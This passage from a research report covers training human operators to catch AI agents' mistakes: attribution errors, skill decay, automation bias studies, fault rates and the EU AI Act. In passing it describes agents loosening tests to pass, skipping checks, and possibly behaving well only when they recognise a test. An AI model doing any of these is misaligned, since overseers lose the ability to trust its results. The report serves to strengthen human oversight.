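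Trainers should present the Mythos 5 case alongside four other incidents Anthropic has described, in which Claude models acted on the open internet during cybersecurity tests. In those tests, the operator had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it. A false belief is a far more plausible explanation when the operator supplied it. An engineer who had studied only Mythos 5 could easily read too much intent into these incidents.

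### A trial that would count both errors

None of the training experiments described so far had people judge an AI's intent and counted their mistakes in both directions. The game that reduced the fundamental attribution error comes closest, but it dealt with judgments of people and corrected only one tendency. A trial for operators could look like this.

The trainers collect 72 records of an agent's work, each with the request, the log, the changes and the summary. Every record contains something questionable, such as a loosened test, a skipped check or a file that the agent had no obvious reason to open. The cause is a slip in a third of the records, a misread request in another third, and a goal the agent was pursuing in the rest. Each kind of act appears in all three sets, so operators can't tell the cause from the act alone.

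The trainers build the answer key by running each case 20 times under each of the three conditions in the table on loosened tests, which makes 4,320 runs for 72 cases. They keep only the cases that show a clear pattern. Many real cases will give mixed results, so the trainers will need to start with more than 72. The runs cost money but take little of anyone's time.

Operators see only the original run. They give the probability that the agent would repeat the action if the request ruled it out, and if an honest route were just as quick. They never have to say whether the agent "meant it". They then choose the most likely of the three explanations. Calling a slip or a misreading a pursued goal counts as over-attribution, and the reverse counts as under-attribution.

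Everyone judges 24 cases before training and 24 new ones afterwards. In between, chance decides which of four things they do:

| Group | What they do | If the training only shifts suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Practice | Judge 24 cases and see the reruns after each one | One error falls and the other rises |
| "Only a machine" | Hear a lesson on next-word prediction | Less over-attribution, more under-attribution |
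| Alarming stories | Read about agents that deceived people | More over-attribution, less under-attribution |
| Control | Spend the same time on unrelated material | No change beyond the effect of retaking a test |

The practice works if both errors fall by more than they do in the control group. The trial includes the two lessons because each could look successful to a researcher who counted only one error. With 100 operators in each group, the trial could estimate the difference between two groups' rates of spotting goals an agent is pursuing to within about 6 percentage points, if operators' true rates have a standard deviation of around 15 points.

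The trainers should also test how far operators rely on the agent's own account. In half of the final cases, they could replace the agent's explanation of the questionable act with one from a similar case that had a different cause. Operators whose answers match the substituted explanation rather than the log would probably have misjudged Mythos 5 too.

An agent that recognises the reruns as tests would make the answer key unreliable, because it might behave well in the runs meant to show what goal it is pursuing. The trainers can make reruns look like ordinary work and discard any in which the agent mentions a test in its log. That won't catch an agent that notices the test without writing it down.

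## Whether training carries over to new agents and how long it lasts

If the billing engineer trains in January and scores much worse on a retest in July, she may have forgotten what she learned, or the agent may have changed so much that her training no longer applies. Repeating the January course would help if she has forgotten, but would drill her in outdated rules if the agent has changed.

A trainer can distinguish forgetting from a change in the agent by saving some of the January agent's outputs and testing the engineer on those as well as on the current agent's. If she does badly on both, she has probably forgotten. If she does well on the old outputs and badly on the new ones, the agent has changed. With 20 faults in each batch, the result will be too imprecise to assess one engineer but useful for a team of a few dozen.

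*Factors Influencing Attenuating Skill Decay in High-Risk Industries* (Klostermann, Conein and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar distinction for industrial operators. It reviews 58 studies and separates temporal transfer, using a skill after a long time without practice, from adaptive transfer, using it in a new situation. The two seem to need partly different training. Drilling people on a set of tasks helped them remember but not adapt, while teaching them how the parts of a system affect one another helped with both. People with better memories kept their skills longer but were no better at adapting them.

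### How long debiasing lasts

Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021), in *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, looked for experiments that had tested people at least two weeks after debiasing training, or had secretly measured their behaviour outside the training setting. Of 52 articles, 12 qualified. All 12 tested retention, but none beyond 12 weeks. Only one, the car-racing case by Sellier and colleagues, tested behaviour outside the training setting. The reviewers concluded that there isn't enough evidence that such training substantially improves decisions in real life.

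The evidence on retention is better than that verdict suggests. Most of the experiments found that games still reduced bias after 8 or 12 weeks. The evidence is narrow, though, because 11 of the 12 studies tested games or videos, mostly on the same six biases. Retaking a test also helps by itself. In one study, people who had watched an unrelated video were less biased eight weeks later than straight after it, although they improved less than people who had played a game.

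Korteling and colleagues misread their only example of transfer. They write that training transferred for about 19% of the students, which they call a low number, but the 19% is the relative fall in the share of students who chose to race. Nobody knows how many students applied what they had learned. The reviewers are still right that a single experiment can't support much.

A second session seems worthwhile. In three of the four studies that tried one, playing a game twice reduced bias more than playing it once. In one of those three, the advantage appeared only after 12 weeks, so a trainer who tested people only on the day of the session would have missed it.

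A later review by Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues (2025), *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases*, covers more training methods, in 54 randomised trials with 10,941 students. The average effect was 0.26 standard deviations, which would put the typical trained student ahead of about 60% of untrained ones. Every trial had an unclear or high risk of bias in its methods, and the review does not establish whether the gains carry over beyond the classroom. According to *Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?*, the team's summary for general readers, overconfidence responded well to training with good feedback, but confirmation bias hardly changed. The missing-neighbour game's large effect on confirmation bias therefore looks unusual.

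The effects of longer courses may last longer. Florida State University (2026) reports that 16 months after a semester-long course in critical thinking, students were still better at avoiding several biases than students who had taken other philosophy courses. The students weren't randomly assigned, so the two groups may have differed to begin with. *A large-scale study and six-month follow-up of an intervention* (Martínez, Matute and colleagues, 2024) also found long-lasting effects from teaching high-school students to stop seeing causes where there were none.

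These courses taught rules that don't go out of date, such as ignoring money already spent when making a decision. A lesson about a particular agent, such as "the agent gets annual plans wrong", may no longer be true after the next release.

### Skills that fade without use

The best estimate of how quickly people forget practical skills comes from *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a meta-analysis of 457 reports. People who didn't use a skill lost half of the accuracy they had gained from training after about 6.5 months, and half of the speed they had gained after about 13 months. If reviewing an agent's work is similar, an engineer could still review quickly after several months without practice and not notice that she has become less accurate.

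Reviewing may not be very similar to the skills in the meta-analysis, which have a physical component. Klostermann and colleagues report that long, fixed sequences of steps fade fastest, while continuous work such as problem-solving and judgement fades more slowly. The engineer also reviews fixes every day, but if the agent is right 95% of the time, she gets little practice at recognising bad ones, which is the most important part of the job.

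Even a short refresher can help a lot. Frank and Kluge (2018), in *Is there one best way to support skill retention?*, ran three experiments, each with 80 engineering students who learned to start up a simulated waste-water plant. A week later, some students got a refresher of about 30 minutes. In the third week, everyone had to start the plant again without help. The table shows how many litres they purified at the end of training and in the third week:

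| Procedure | No refresher | Practice refresher |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed steps | 337 → 83 | 329 → 207 |
| Steps that depend on conditions | 396 → 19 | 378 → 106 |
| Two procedures at once | 490 → 44 | 435 → 294 |

These figures exaggerate the forgetting, because the training score was each student's best of four attempts and the later score came from a single attempt. Comparing the columns is fairer. Rehearsing on a computer, by putting the steps in order and finding errors in a written procedure, generally helped less than practice. In the second experiment, students who had rehearsed this way purified less than one litre on average.

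### When the AI gives the answers

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to the idea that using AI every day gives operators all the practice they need. In three sessions over four weeks, 67 people judged whether news items were real or fake, discussed the same items with a chatbot that argued for the right answer, and then judged new items alone.

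The chatbot raised people's accuracy by about 21 percentage points while they were using it. But their accuracy on the new items they judged afterwards was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in the first session. Almost all of the decline came from fake items, which people increasingly failed to spot.

Accuracy at the start of each session, before anyone had used the chatbot, is a better measure of whether AI eroded lasting skill than accuracy later in the session. It fell by 6.8 points, but the interval runs from a fall of 15.3 to a rise of 1.7, so there may have been no loss. Rani and colleagues suggest that short-term dependence or tiredness explains part of the steeper fall later in the session. No group did the sessions without AI, so boredom or harder items could also have contributed. The safer conclusion is that a month of being told the right answers did not measurably improve people's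 ability to find them on their own.

The chatbot's style may matter. People tended to be more accurate at the start of sessions when their conversations included more guiding questions, and less accurate when the chatbot gave them the answer immediately. These correlations are exploratory, but they fit the advice to let the engineer commit to a judgement before she sees the answer.

*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) uses a mathematical model to explore how delegating to AI might affect a person's skill over time. In the model, a person delegates more whenever the AI does better than she does, and her skill grows when she works and shrinks when she delegates. She ends up either highly skilled and delegating little, or unskilled and delegating everything, and a small difference at the start can decide which. A better AI makes the second outcome more likely.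 This is a conjecture, since the model isn't based on new data, but it is a reason for trainers to worry about operators' reviewing skills even while the agents improve.

### What happens when an AI gets worse

None of the training experiments described so far taught people about one AI and then tested them on its successor. The nearest evidence comes from a chess experiment in which the quality of the AI's advice changed while the task stayed the same. Liu (2026) reanalysed its data in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*. People chose a move, saw an AI's advice and made a final choice, 30 times in all. For one group, the AI's accuracy fell from 80% to 20% after the twentieth move.

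This group had made good final choices 70% of the time in the ten moves before the change. In the next five moves, they did so 21% of the time, about what they would have scored by copying the AI. In the last five, this rose to 33%. Their first choices, made without advice, showed no comparable drop, so they had kept a habit that no longer suited the AI rather than become worse at chess.

Liu summarises such episodes with a measure of how much performance survives:

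FR = 1 − (1/K) Σₖ max(0, 1 − pₖ)

where K is the number of periods after the change and pₖ is performance in period k divided by performance before it. Here p is 0.21/0.70, or 0.30, in the first period and 0.33/0.70, or 0.47, in the second. FR is therefore about 0.39, which means people kept about 39% of their earlier performance. Of the 48 people whose own scores were high enough to analyse this way, only 4 got back to 90% of their earlier level. They had just ten moves to do it, though, and might have recovered further with more.

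A fall from 80% to 20% is extreme for an agent's overall performance, but an update could make an agent that much worse at one type of task. The experiment provides less evidence about the more common case, in which an agent improves, because Liu uses the group whose AI got better only as a comparison.

Judging their own performance better may not help people much when an AI gives bad advice. Liu also reanalysed data from the logic tutorial that had made people better at estimating their own scores. On problems where the AI was wrong, people who took the tutorial did no better afterwards. The estimated effect was −1.4 percentage points, with an interval from −8.9 to +6.0.

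Some lessons about change may carry over to new agents. Operators can apply Chiang and Yin's short warning about data unlike an AI's training data to any agent, because it describes a kind of situation to distrust rather than one model's faults.

### Which kinds of transfer have evidence

"Does it transfer?" covers several questions, and the evidence differs between them:

| Transfer | Example | Best evidence |
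|---|---|---|
| Across tasks | From billing fixes to security fixes | Mixed. The missing-neighbour game also reduced forms of confirmation bias it hadn't taught, but practice on trivia carried over weakly, if at all, to petroleum engineering |
| Across types of error | From faulty code to missing warnings | Poor. In Berlin, students who had met missed alarms were no better at catching a wrong diagnosis |
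| Across models | From the January agent to its successor | Almost none. The chess data show that old habits can do harm after a change |
| From test to job | From the classroom to Monday's fixes | One field experiment, by Sellier and colleagues, with students and a business case |

Operators will need transfer across models most often, but it is the least studied kind of transfer. An engineer's knowledge of where an agent fails will probably go out of date before she forgets it. She might lose half of her training gains in 6.5 months. At the doubling rate METR found in late 2026, the length of task that agents can manage would grow about three and a half times in that period. A company that always switched to the newest model could also change agents several times in those months if new models arrived as fast as they did in autumn 2026.

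Other parts of her training should last longer. Working out what refund a customer is owed before reading the agent's summary is a good habit with any agent. It makes sense for trainers to teach such habits separately and to put the agent's known weak spots on a dated list, so that operators know which lessons will go out of date.

### A better agent with different faults

In this invented example, the engineer trained on an agent that got 100 of 500 billing fixes (20%) wrong. Of the 100 faulty fixes, 80 were among the 125 that involved annual plans, so she learned to check annual plans closely and skim the rest. To keep the sums simple, we assume that a close check finds every fault and a skim finds none.

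The company then switches to an agent that gets only 4% wrong. The new agent handles annual plans well, but it often miscalculates refunds in foreign currencies. Of its 20 faulty fixes, 18 are among the 50 fixes that involve foreign currencies, and 2 involve annual plans.

| | Old agent, old rule | New agent, old rule | New agent, new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty fixes, of 500 | 100 | 20 | 20 |
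| Close checks | 125 | 125 | 50 |
| Faults caught | 80 | 2 | 18 |
| Faults that reach customers | 20 | 18 | 2 |

The new agent makes one fifth as many mistakes, but almost as many reach customers because the operator is looking in the wrong place. Her detection rate has fallen from 80% to 10%, although she has forgotten nothing. A manager who counted only customer complaints would see a slight improvement.

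She also underestimates the new agent's competence on some fixes and overestimates it on others. She expects 64% of annual-plan fixes to be faulty, when fewer than 2% are. She expects about 5% of all other fixes to be faulty, but 36% of those involving foreign currencies are. Telling her to trust the agent more would correct her belief about annual plans but worsen her belief about foreign currencies.

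Experience may not correct her quickly. She finds only two faults in 125 close checks, so she may reasonably decide to check less. If she instead closely checked 60 of the fixes she normally skims, she would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one fault. But one fault wouldn't show her the pattern. The trainer could find it faster by giving the new agent old bugs with known fixes and sorting its failures by type.

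Telling the engineer that the agent has changed should also help. Suppose her experience of the old agent leads her to expect 80% of fixes to be right. Under Trattner's formula for how people estimate reliability, if she gives that experience the weight of 200 fixes, seeing the new agent get 48 of 50 right will raise her estimate only to 83%. If she knows it's a different agent and gives her old experience the weight of just five fixes, the same 50 will raise her estimate to about 95%, close to the true 96%. The formula is untested for this purpose, and it covers only the overall rate, so she would still need to learn about the currencies.

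That lesson should include the new agent's successes too. The failure-heavy exercise that He and colleagues tested showed no benefit, and an engineer who sees only the currency faults could underrate an agent that is much better than the last one.

### When to refresh

A reasonable rule is to refresh operators' training whenever the agent changes in a way that affects its failures, and at least every three months otherwise. A change to the harness or to the files the agent can open matters as much as a new model.

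When a new version arrives, the trainer reruns the old bugs on it and compares failure rates by type. If the old agent got 10 of 50 date fixes wrong and the new one gets 2 wrong, a gap that large would occur by chance only about 3 times in 100 if the agents were equally good. Detecting a smaller gap takes more cases. If the failure rates are similar, a short note to operators is enough. If the pattern has changed, each operator judges about 20 of the new agent's outputs and gets feedback on each one. The batch should include faults of the types the new agent is prone to and correct work of the types the old agent often got wrong. The trainer should also tell operators the real failure rate, since they can't infer it from 20 outputs.

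At ten minutes per output, that takes over three hours. Repeating it every two months would take each person about 20 hours a year, so skipping a session when little has changed saves a lot of time.

The three-monthly session is meant to counter forgetting, and mainly needs to cover faults that operators rarely meet. If people lose accuracy at a steady rate and half of the gain is gone after 6.5 months, about a quarter is gone after three. A first refresher within a week or two of the original course also seems sensible, because Frank and Kluge's students had lost so much by the third week. Regulators already require recurrent training in aviation and nuclear power. In first aid, *Training interval, feedback, and retention in cardiopulmonary resuscitation education* found that spaced sessions were associated with better retention than a single session.

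Some parts of this rule have much better support than others:

| Part of the rule | Basis | How firm |
|---|---|---|
| Hold refreshers at all | Studies of industrial operators and first aid | Good, though mostly for fixed procedures |
| Practise instead of rereading | Frank and Kluge's experiments | Fair |
| Every three months | Rate of forgetting for physical skills | Extrapolation |
| After a change in the agent | The chess data and the arithmetic above | Conjecture |
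| About 20 outputs | Cost and common sense | Conjecture |

A company with enough operators could run its own test of the fourth part. When it next changes agents, it could give the session to a randomly chosen half of the operators immediately and to the other half a week later. Between the two sessions, it could have both groups judge the same outputs from the new agent.

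## What trained operators catch and miss when they oversee agents

Companies train operators so that fewer of an agent's mistakes reach customers, but most experiments so far have measured earlier steps, such as what people believed about an AI or how often they followed its advice. Accurate beliefs should help an operator decide where to look, but she still has to find the fault. Two studies from 2026 suggest that people often miss faults even when they are actively checking and feel sure of the result.

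### An average that hides lost corrections

For *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 online workers on 3,957 questions. Many of the questions resembled oversight work, such as deciding whether an agent's plan was unsafe or whether a model was lying. Some people answered alone and others had help from an AI. In one version, Anthropic's Sonnet model suggested up to three answers in random order, each with a short reason, without indicating which it preferred. The researchers counted the most common answer among three workers as the human answer.

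People working alone got 62.5% of the questions right, and Sonnet got 65.3%. People working alone were right on 36.7% of the questions Sonnet got wrong. With Sonnet's suggestions, people's overall accuracy was almost the same, at 61.7%, but they were right on only 20.6% of the questions Sonnet got wrong.

The overall figure barely moved because people did better on the questions that Sonnet got right. Per 1,000 questions, the published percentages work out as follows:

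| Right answers | People alone | People with Sonnet's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet right (653 questions) | 498 | 546 |
| Sonnet wrong (347 questions) | 127 | 71 |
| All 1,000 | 625 | 617 |

People given suggestions gave 48 more right answers where Sonnet was right and 56 fewer where it was wrong. These changes would nearly cancel out in an exam score. The 48 extra right answers have some value in oversight, because they mean less good work is needlessly rejected. But if missing a fault does much more harm than rejecting good work, people who correct 44% fewer of the AI's errors are worse overseers.

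Overall accuracy can rise even while this happens. In the other version of the help, Google's Gemini split each question into parts and filled in the ones it was confident about. People's overall accuracy was 64.5%, two points higher than without help, but their accuracy on questions that Gemini got wrong was 21.8%, compared with 36.2% without help. The same pattern appeared when people judged an agent's detailed plans. They recognised 89.7% of the unsafe plans without help and 81.2% or 84.9% with it, depending on the version, but they did better on the safe plans with help.

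Offering alternatives didn't protect people much. On questions about lying, when Sonnet's top-ranked answer was wrong but another of its suggestions was right, people who chose one of the suggestions picked the right one only 11% of the time. They couldn't see the ranking, so they weren't simply deferring to it. Perhaps the top-ranked answer also came with the most convincing reason.

The study doesn't prove that the help caused the lost corrections, because the researchers collected each condition separately and their records don't establish that they assigned people at random. The AI helpers had no web search, although the models whose answers served as the benchmark did for some questions. On one set of factual questions, accuracy was 26.3 points lower with Sonnet's suggestions, and poor suggestions may explain part of that. Shi and colleagues chose questions that models often got wrong,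 so these error rates are much higher than an operator should expect from a good agent. They didn't train people to resist wrong suggestions, so nobody knows how many of the 56 lost corrections training would have preserved.

### Checks that couldn't reveal the fault

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how people check an agent's work by having 36 participants use a coding agent on six short Python programming tasks. The agent's code was correct on two tasks and visibly failed an automatic check on two others. On the remaining two, it had a silent defect, meaning that it passed the check but broke a less obvious requirement. The instructions said that the check covered only basic functions. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

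They left 43 of 71 silent defects unresolved. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Few of them had simply waved the code through. In 65 of the 71 cases, they did at least one check beyond the compulsory one. The 43 failures happened at different points:

| Where the oversight failed | Cases |
|---|---|
| No check beyond the compulsory one | 6 |
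| Only general checks, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to check its own code | 23 |
| Tested a particular risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |

One task was much like the billing engineer's. The agent had to calculate what a member owed, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not have exposed the error. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the balance should then be zero. To think of that test, a participant had to ask what could go wrong with refunds before checking whether the code seemed to work.

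Participants resolved the refund defect 75% of the time but the hardest defect only 8%. The overall miss rate of about 60% therefore depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted, and it isn't an estimate of how often professional engineers miss defects.

Skill in Python seemed to help more than experience with AI agents, which made no clear difference. Advanced programmers resolved 57% of the silent defects, intermediate ones 39% and beginners 17%, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. A course about agents may therefore do little for an operator who doesn't know enough about the work to design a good test.

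Outcome feedback may have helped too. After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed on a broader set of tests. In the second round they resolved 51% of the silent defects, up from 28% in the first. Their checks produced evidence of the defect in 57% of cases, up from 42%, and they recognised the defect in 54%, up from 31%, though they didn't check more often. Their average confidence hardly changed, going from 4.17 to 4.09.

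People's oversight seems to have improved, but their calibration didn't. A trainer who measured only confidence would have concluded that the feedback failed. The study had no group without feedback, though, so practice may explain part of the gain. After the first results, one participant said they suspected "a trap in the questions", which an engineer at work has less reason to expect.

### Experienced radiologists and wrong advice

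If knowing the work protects operators, experts should be the hardest to mislead. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested this with 27 radiologists, who read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. Each suggestion was a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

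| Radiologists | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the advice was wrong, the most experienced radiologists did more than twice as well as the least experienced, but they still gave the wrong rating more than half the time. As in the trial with AI-trained doctors, some of the drop may come from losing good advice. Sánchez adds that the AI made errors far more often than the systems hospitals use, and that the readings had no consequences for patients.

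Experts did better in a smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulging blood vessels) in brain scans. When the AI wrongly marked a suspected aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 23% of the scans as unremarkable, compared with 63% without the AI. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable with or without the AI. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect on the experts. Experience helped in both experiments, but by different amounts.

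An AI's failure to flag a problem can mislead experts too. Sánchez describes a study in which ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The readers' additional misses with the AI were errors of omission, like the engineer's with the annual plans.

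Yet working with AI can improve the overall result. In a Swedish screening trial of 105,934 women, which Sánchez also reviews, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the standard reading by two radiologists, and cut the reading workload by 44%. If the AI made radiologists overlook some cancers, it must have helped them find more. A hospital can reasonably accept that tradeoff, but the higher detection rate doesn't show that its radiologists are a reliable safeguard when the AI is wrong, because the rate doesn't separate the cancers the AI pointed out from those it missed.

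### Knowing how often an agent fails

Even if the engineer knows that five in every 100 of her agent's fixes are wrong, she still has to work out which five. If she rejected five at random from each batch of 100, she would catch an average of one bad fix every four batches.

The failure rate still helps her decide whether to use the agent at all and how strict to be. Knowing where the failures cluster is more useful. If three of the five bad fixes are among the ten that involve foreign currencies, she can concentrate on those ten. But the other seven are fine, so to find the bad ones she has to know how a refund in another currency should work. Better attributions help her decide where to spend her time, but checking the fixes takes a different skill.

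Shi and colleagues tested rules that chose between the human's answer and the AI's, mostly by comparing how confident each was. A perfect rule, which took the right answer whenever either had it, would have scored 78.0% with Sonnet and unassisted people, nearly 13 points more than Sonnet alone. The researchers tested 260 combinations of question set, confidence measure and type of help. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, those rules scored an average of 0.3 points lower than always using the better of the two sources.

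The problem was again discrimination, or separating correct answers from errors. Sonnet's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.73, better than chance (0.5) but low enough to leave many confident errors. Adjusting the confidence figures to match the models' real accuracy improved calibration but did not reliably make errors easier to pick out.

### One thousand actions, twenty faults or two

How much a better operator achieves also depends on how many faults there are to find. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, 20 of them faulty. An operator who misses 70% of faults lets 14 through. After training that halves her miss rate to 35%, she lets 7 through. Now suppose a better agent makes only 2 faulty actions in 1,000:

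| | 20 faulty | 2 faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Faults missed at 70% | 14 | 1.4 |
| Faults missed at 35% | 7 | 0.7 |
| Extra faults caught thanks to training | 7 | 0.7 |
| Chance that at least one fault gets past the trained operator | Almost certain | 58% |

With the better agent, the same training prevents a tenth as many faults, although the operator has just as much to read. Even untrained, she would let through 1.4 faults with the better agent, compared with 7 after training on the old one. Switching agents therefore helps more than training, if the faults are equally serious. But if one of the better agent's two faults could delete the customer database, a 58% chance of missing at least one is far too high.

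Most of her suspicions will also be wrong. Suppose she rejects 5% of good actions. With 20 faults, she rejects 62 actions after training, 13 of which are faulty. With 2 faults, she rejects about 51, of which only 1.3 are faulty on average. If about 39 of every 40 rejections are mistaken, she may well start to ignore her own doubts.

The trained operator's miss rate probably won't stay at 35% either, because people miss rare things more often. In a 2005 laboratory experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched cluttered pictures for tools. They missed about 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and about 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. People who rarely find anything tend to stop searching sooner and need more evidence before they report something. If rarity pushed the operator's miss rate back up to 70%, she would miss 1.4 of the 2 faults on average,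 the same as if she had never trained.

Dissanayake and colleagues found a hint of a similar effect in code review, though that is a different task from spotting a tool in a picture. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task the agent had visibly failed, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so it's weak evidence. Still, an agent with 2 faulty actions in 1,000 will typically be right hundreds of times between faults.

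Training tests usually contain far more faults than real work does, and medical researchers have the same problem. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, set out to examine how radiologists respond to a high share of cancers and to AI support, using a set of mammograms in which half the women had cancer. Standard reading in the Swedish trial found about 5 cancers per 1,000 women, roughly a hundredth of that share. A reasonably precise estimate of an operator's miss rate needs about 90 faults, so at 2 faults per 1,000 actions she would have to review 45,000 actions. Practical tests will therefore use a higher share of faults, and will probably make operators look better than they are at work.

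### What a certificate can hide

Training can do harm if it leads managers to rely on checks that don't work. Suppose the engineer passes her course, and her manager responds by doubling the agent's workload to 2,000 actions, 40 of them faulty. If she now misses only 35% of faults at work, 14 reach customers, as many as before the course. If she did well only in the classroom and still misses 70% at work, 28 reach customers, twice as many as before.

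Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW economic research centre in Germany, complains in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people treat human oversight "as a panacea" and stop worrying about the AI once somebody is watching it.

Qualified people can watch a system for a long time without noticing that it performs badly. Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone evaluated it independently. According to Sánchez, an evaluation of 38,455 hospital stays found that the model had missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians saw its alerts one patient at a time, so none of them could work out its failure rate.

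A record of how often people correct the AI can be misleading too. Shakiba and Chaffey (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, analysed journals in which 145 first-year software engineering students described 172 interventions in an AI's work. About 74% dealt with output that didn't suit the task, and 17% dealt with errors. The journals show that students did more than accept whatever the AI produced. But the students judged correctness themselves, so any error they missed would appear in the journal as a good answer. A manager who counts the engineer's rejections would also miss the errors the engineer didn't notice.

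### What EU law requires anyone to prove

The European Union's AI Act is the most prominent attempt to write these skills into law. It distinguishes between providers, who develop AI systems or put them on the market, and deployers, who use them at work. Three of its provisions matter here:

| Provision | Who must do what | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Article 4 | Providers and deployers must support the AI literacy of staff who work with AI | Applies now, in a weaker form since July |
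| Article 14(4) | Providers of high-risk systems must enable overseers to understand the system's limits and stay aware of automation bias | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system |
| Article 26(2) | Deployers of high-risk systems must choose overseers with competence, training and authority | Same dates |

Article 4 has applied since February 2025 and originally required organisations to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) replaced that with a duty to "take measures to support" the development of AI literacy, and explicitly states that nobody has to guarantee a specific level for any individual. Legislators made the change partly because of the burden on smaller companies. It took effect on 27 July 2026, and Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes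 the new duty as requiring no specific outcome.

A company also doesn't need a certificate to comply with Article 4 of the AI Act. Inside Privacy's *European Commission publishes Q&A on AI literacy* reports that the European Commission considered internal records of training sufficient even under the article's earlier, stricter wording. The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding that people need to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities and risks (Eduverse, *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*). That could include the ability to catch an agent's mistakes, but a company can comply without ever finding out whether its staff can do so.

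Article 14 comes closer to describing the overseer's job. According to the text on activeMind.legal, overseers must be able to monitor the system for anomalies and to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on it. But the article sets no minimum detection rate, and people can be aware of automation bias without resisting it. In the automated monitoring experiment described earlier, teaching people about the bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. The legal paper *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the awareness requirement will be hard to enforce, and that the Act, by focusing on providers, neglects how design and working conditions cause the bias.

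When the high-risk duties start to apply, they won't cover the many systems already on the market unless a system's design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. An agent that repairs billing code probably isn't high-risk, so Article 4 is likely to be the only one of the three articles that applies to the engineer's employer. Articles 14 and 26 are meant for systems like an AI that screens job applicants, and Compliance Kit's *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)* uses a recruiting tool as its example.

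An employer could ask for better evidence than the law requires. A useful certificate would give the operator's results, for instance that she caught 13 of 20 planted faults and rejected 4 of 80 sound fixes. It would also list the agent, the date and the share of faults in the test, so that a manager could see how much the test differed from the work the operator will do.

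## Changing the work when training is not enough

If a trained engineer still misses a third of the planted faults, her company can train her again or change the work. For instance, it could lock the existing tests so that the agent can't loosen them. The agent might find another shortcut, but the engineer would no longer have to watch for loosened tests. The lock would also protect new engineers who haven't been trained yet.

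The case for changing the work is strong because even AI-trained doctors did much worse with flawed advice, and lessons fade or go out of date. A course also can't remove the competing tasks that Parasuraman and Manzey blame for complacency. A change to the review page applies to every fix, including the ones the engineer reads at the end of a long day.

If this argument is right, changing the work should reduce mistakes even among trained people. It should reduce both over-reliance and under-reliance, because a review page that made people reject everything would be no better than a seminar that alarmed them into doing the same. The experiments support the argument fairly well for over-reliance and less well for under-reliance.

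### Judging before looking

Many of these changes are forms of cognitive forcing, which interrupts quick acceptance so that a person has to think. For example, an interface can hide the AI's answer until the person has given her own. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, which use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs", according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026). Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos applied it to AI advice in a 2021 experiment with 199 people. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that forcing reduced over-reliance where explanations had failed. But people often found the most effective versions frustrating or cumbersome, which matters if an engineer has to use one forty times a day.

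Forcing doesn't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the bias caused by AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

Asking people to make their own judgement before seeing the AI's recommendation worked better in an experiment with trainee teachers at a Chinese university, published in September 2026. The teachers worked through 12 classroom problems with AI recommendations, six of which matched the experts' answers and six of which were misleading. One group wrote down its own judgement before seeing each recommendation, and another saw the recommendation first. An answer counted as right only if the teacher chose both the same plan and the same reason as the experts.

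When the recommendations were misleading, teachers who judged first had 1.91 times the odds of answering correctly compared with the other group. If the other group had answered 50% correctly, the teachers who judged first would have answered about 66% correctly. They were also much less likely to copy the misleading plan and reason in full.

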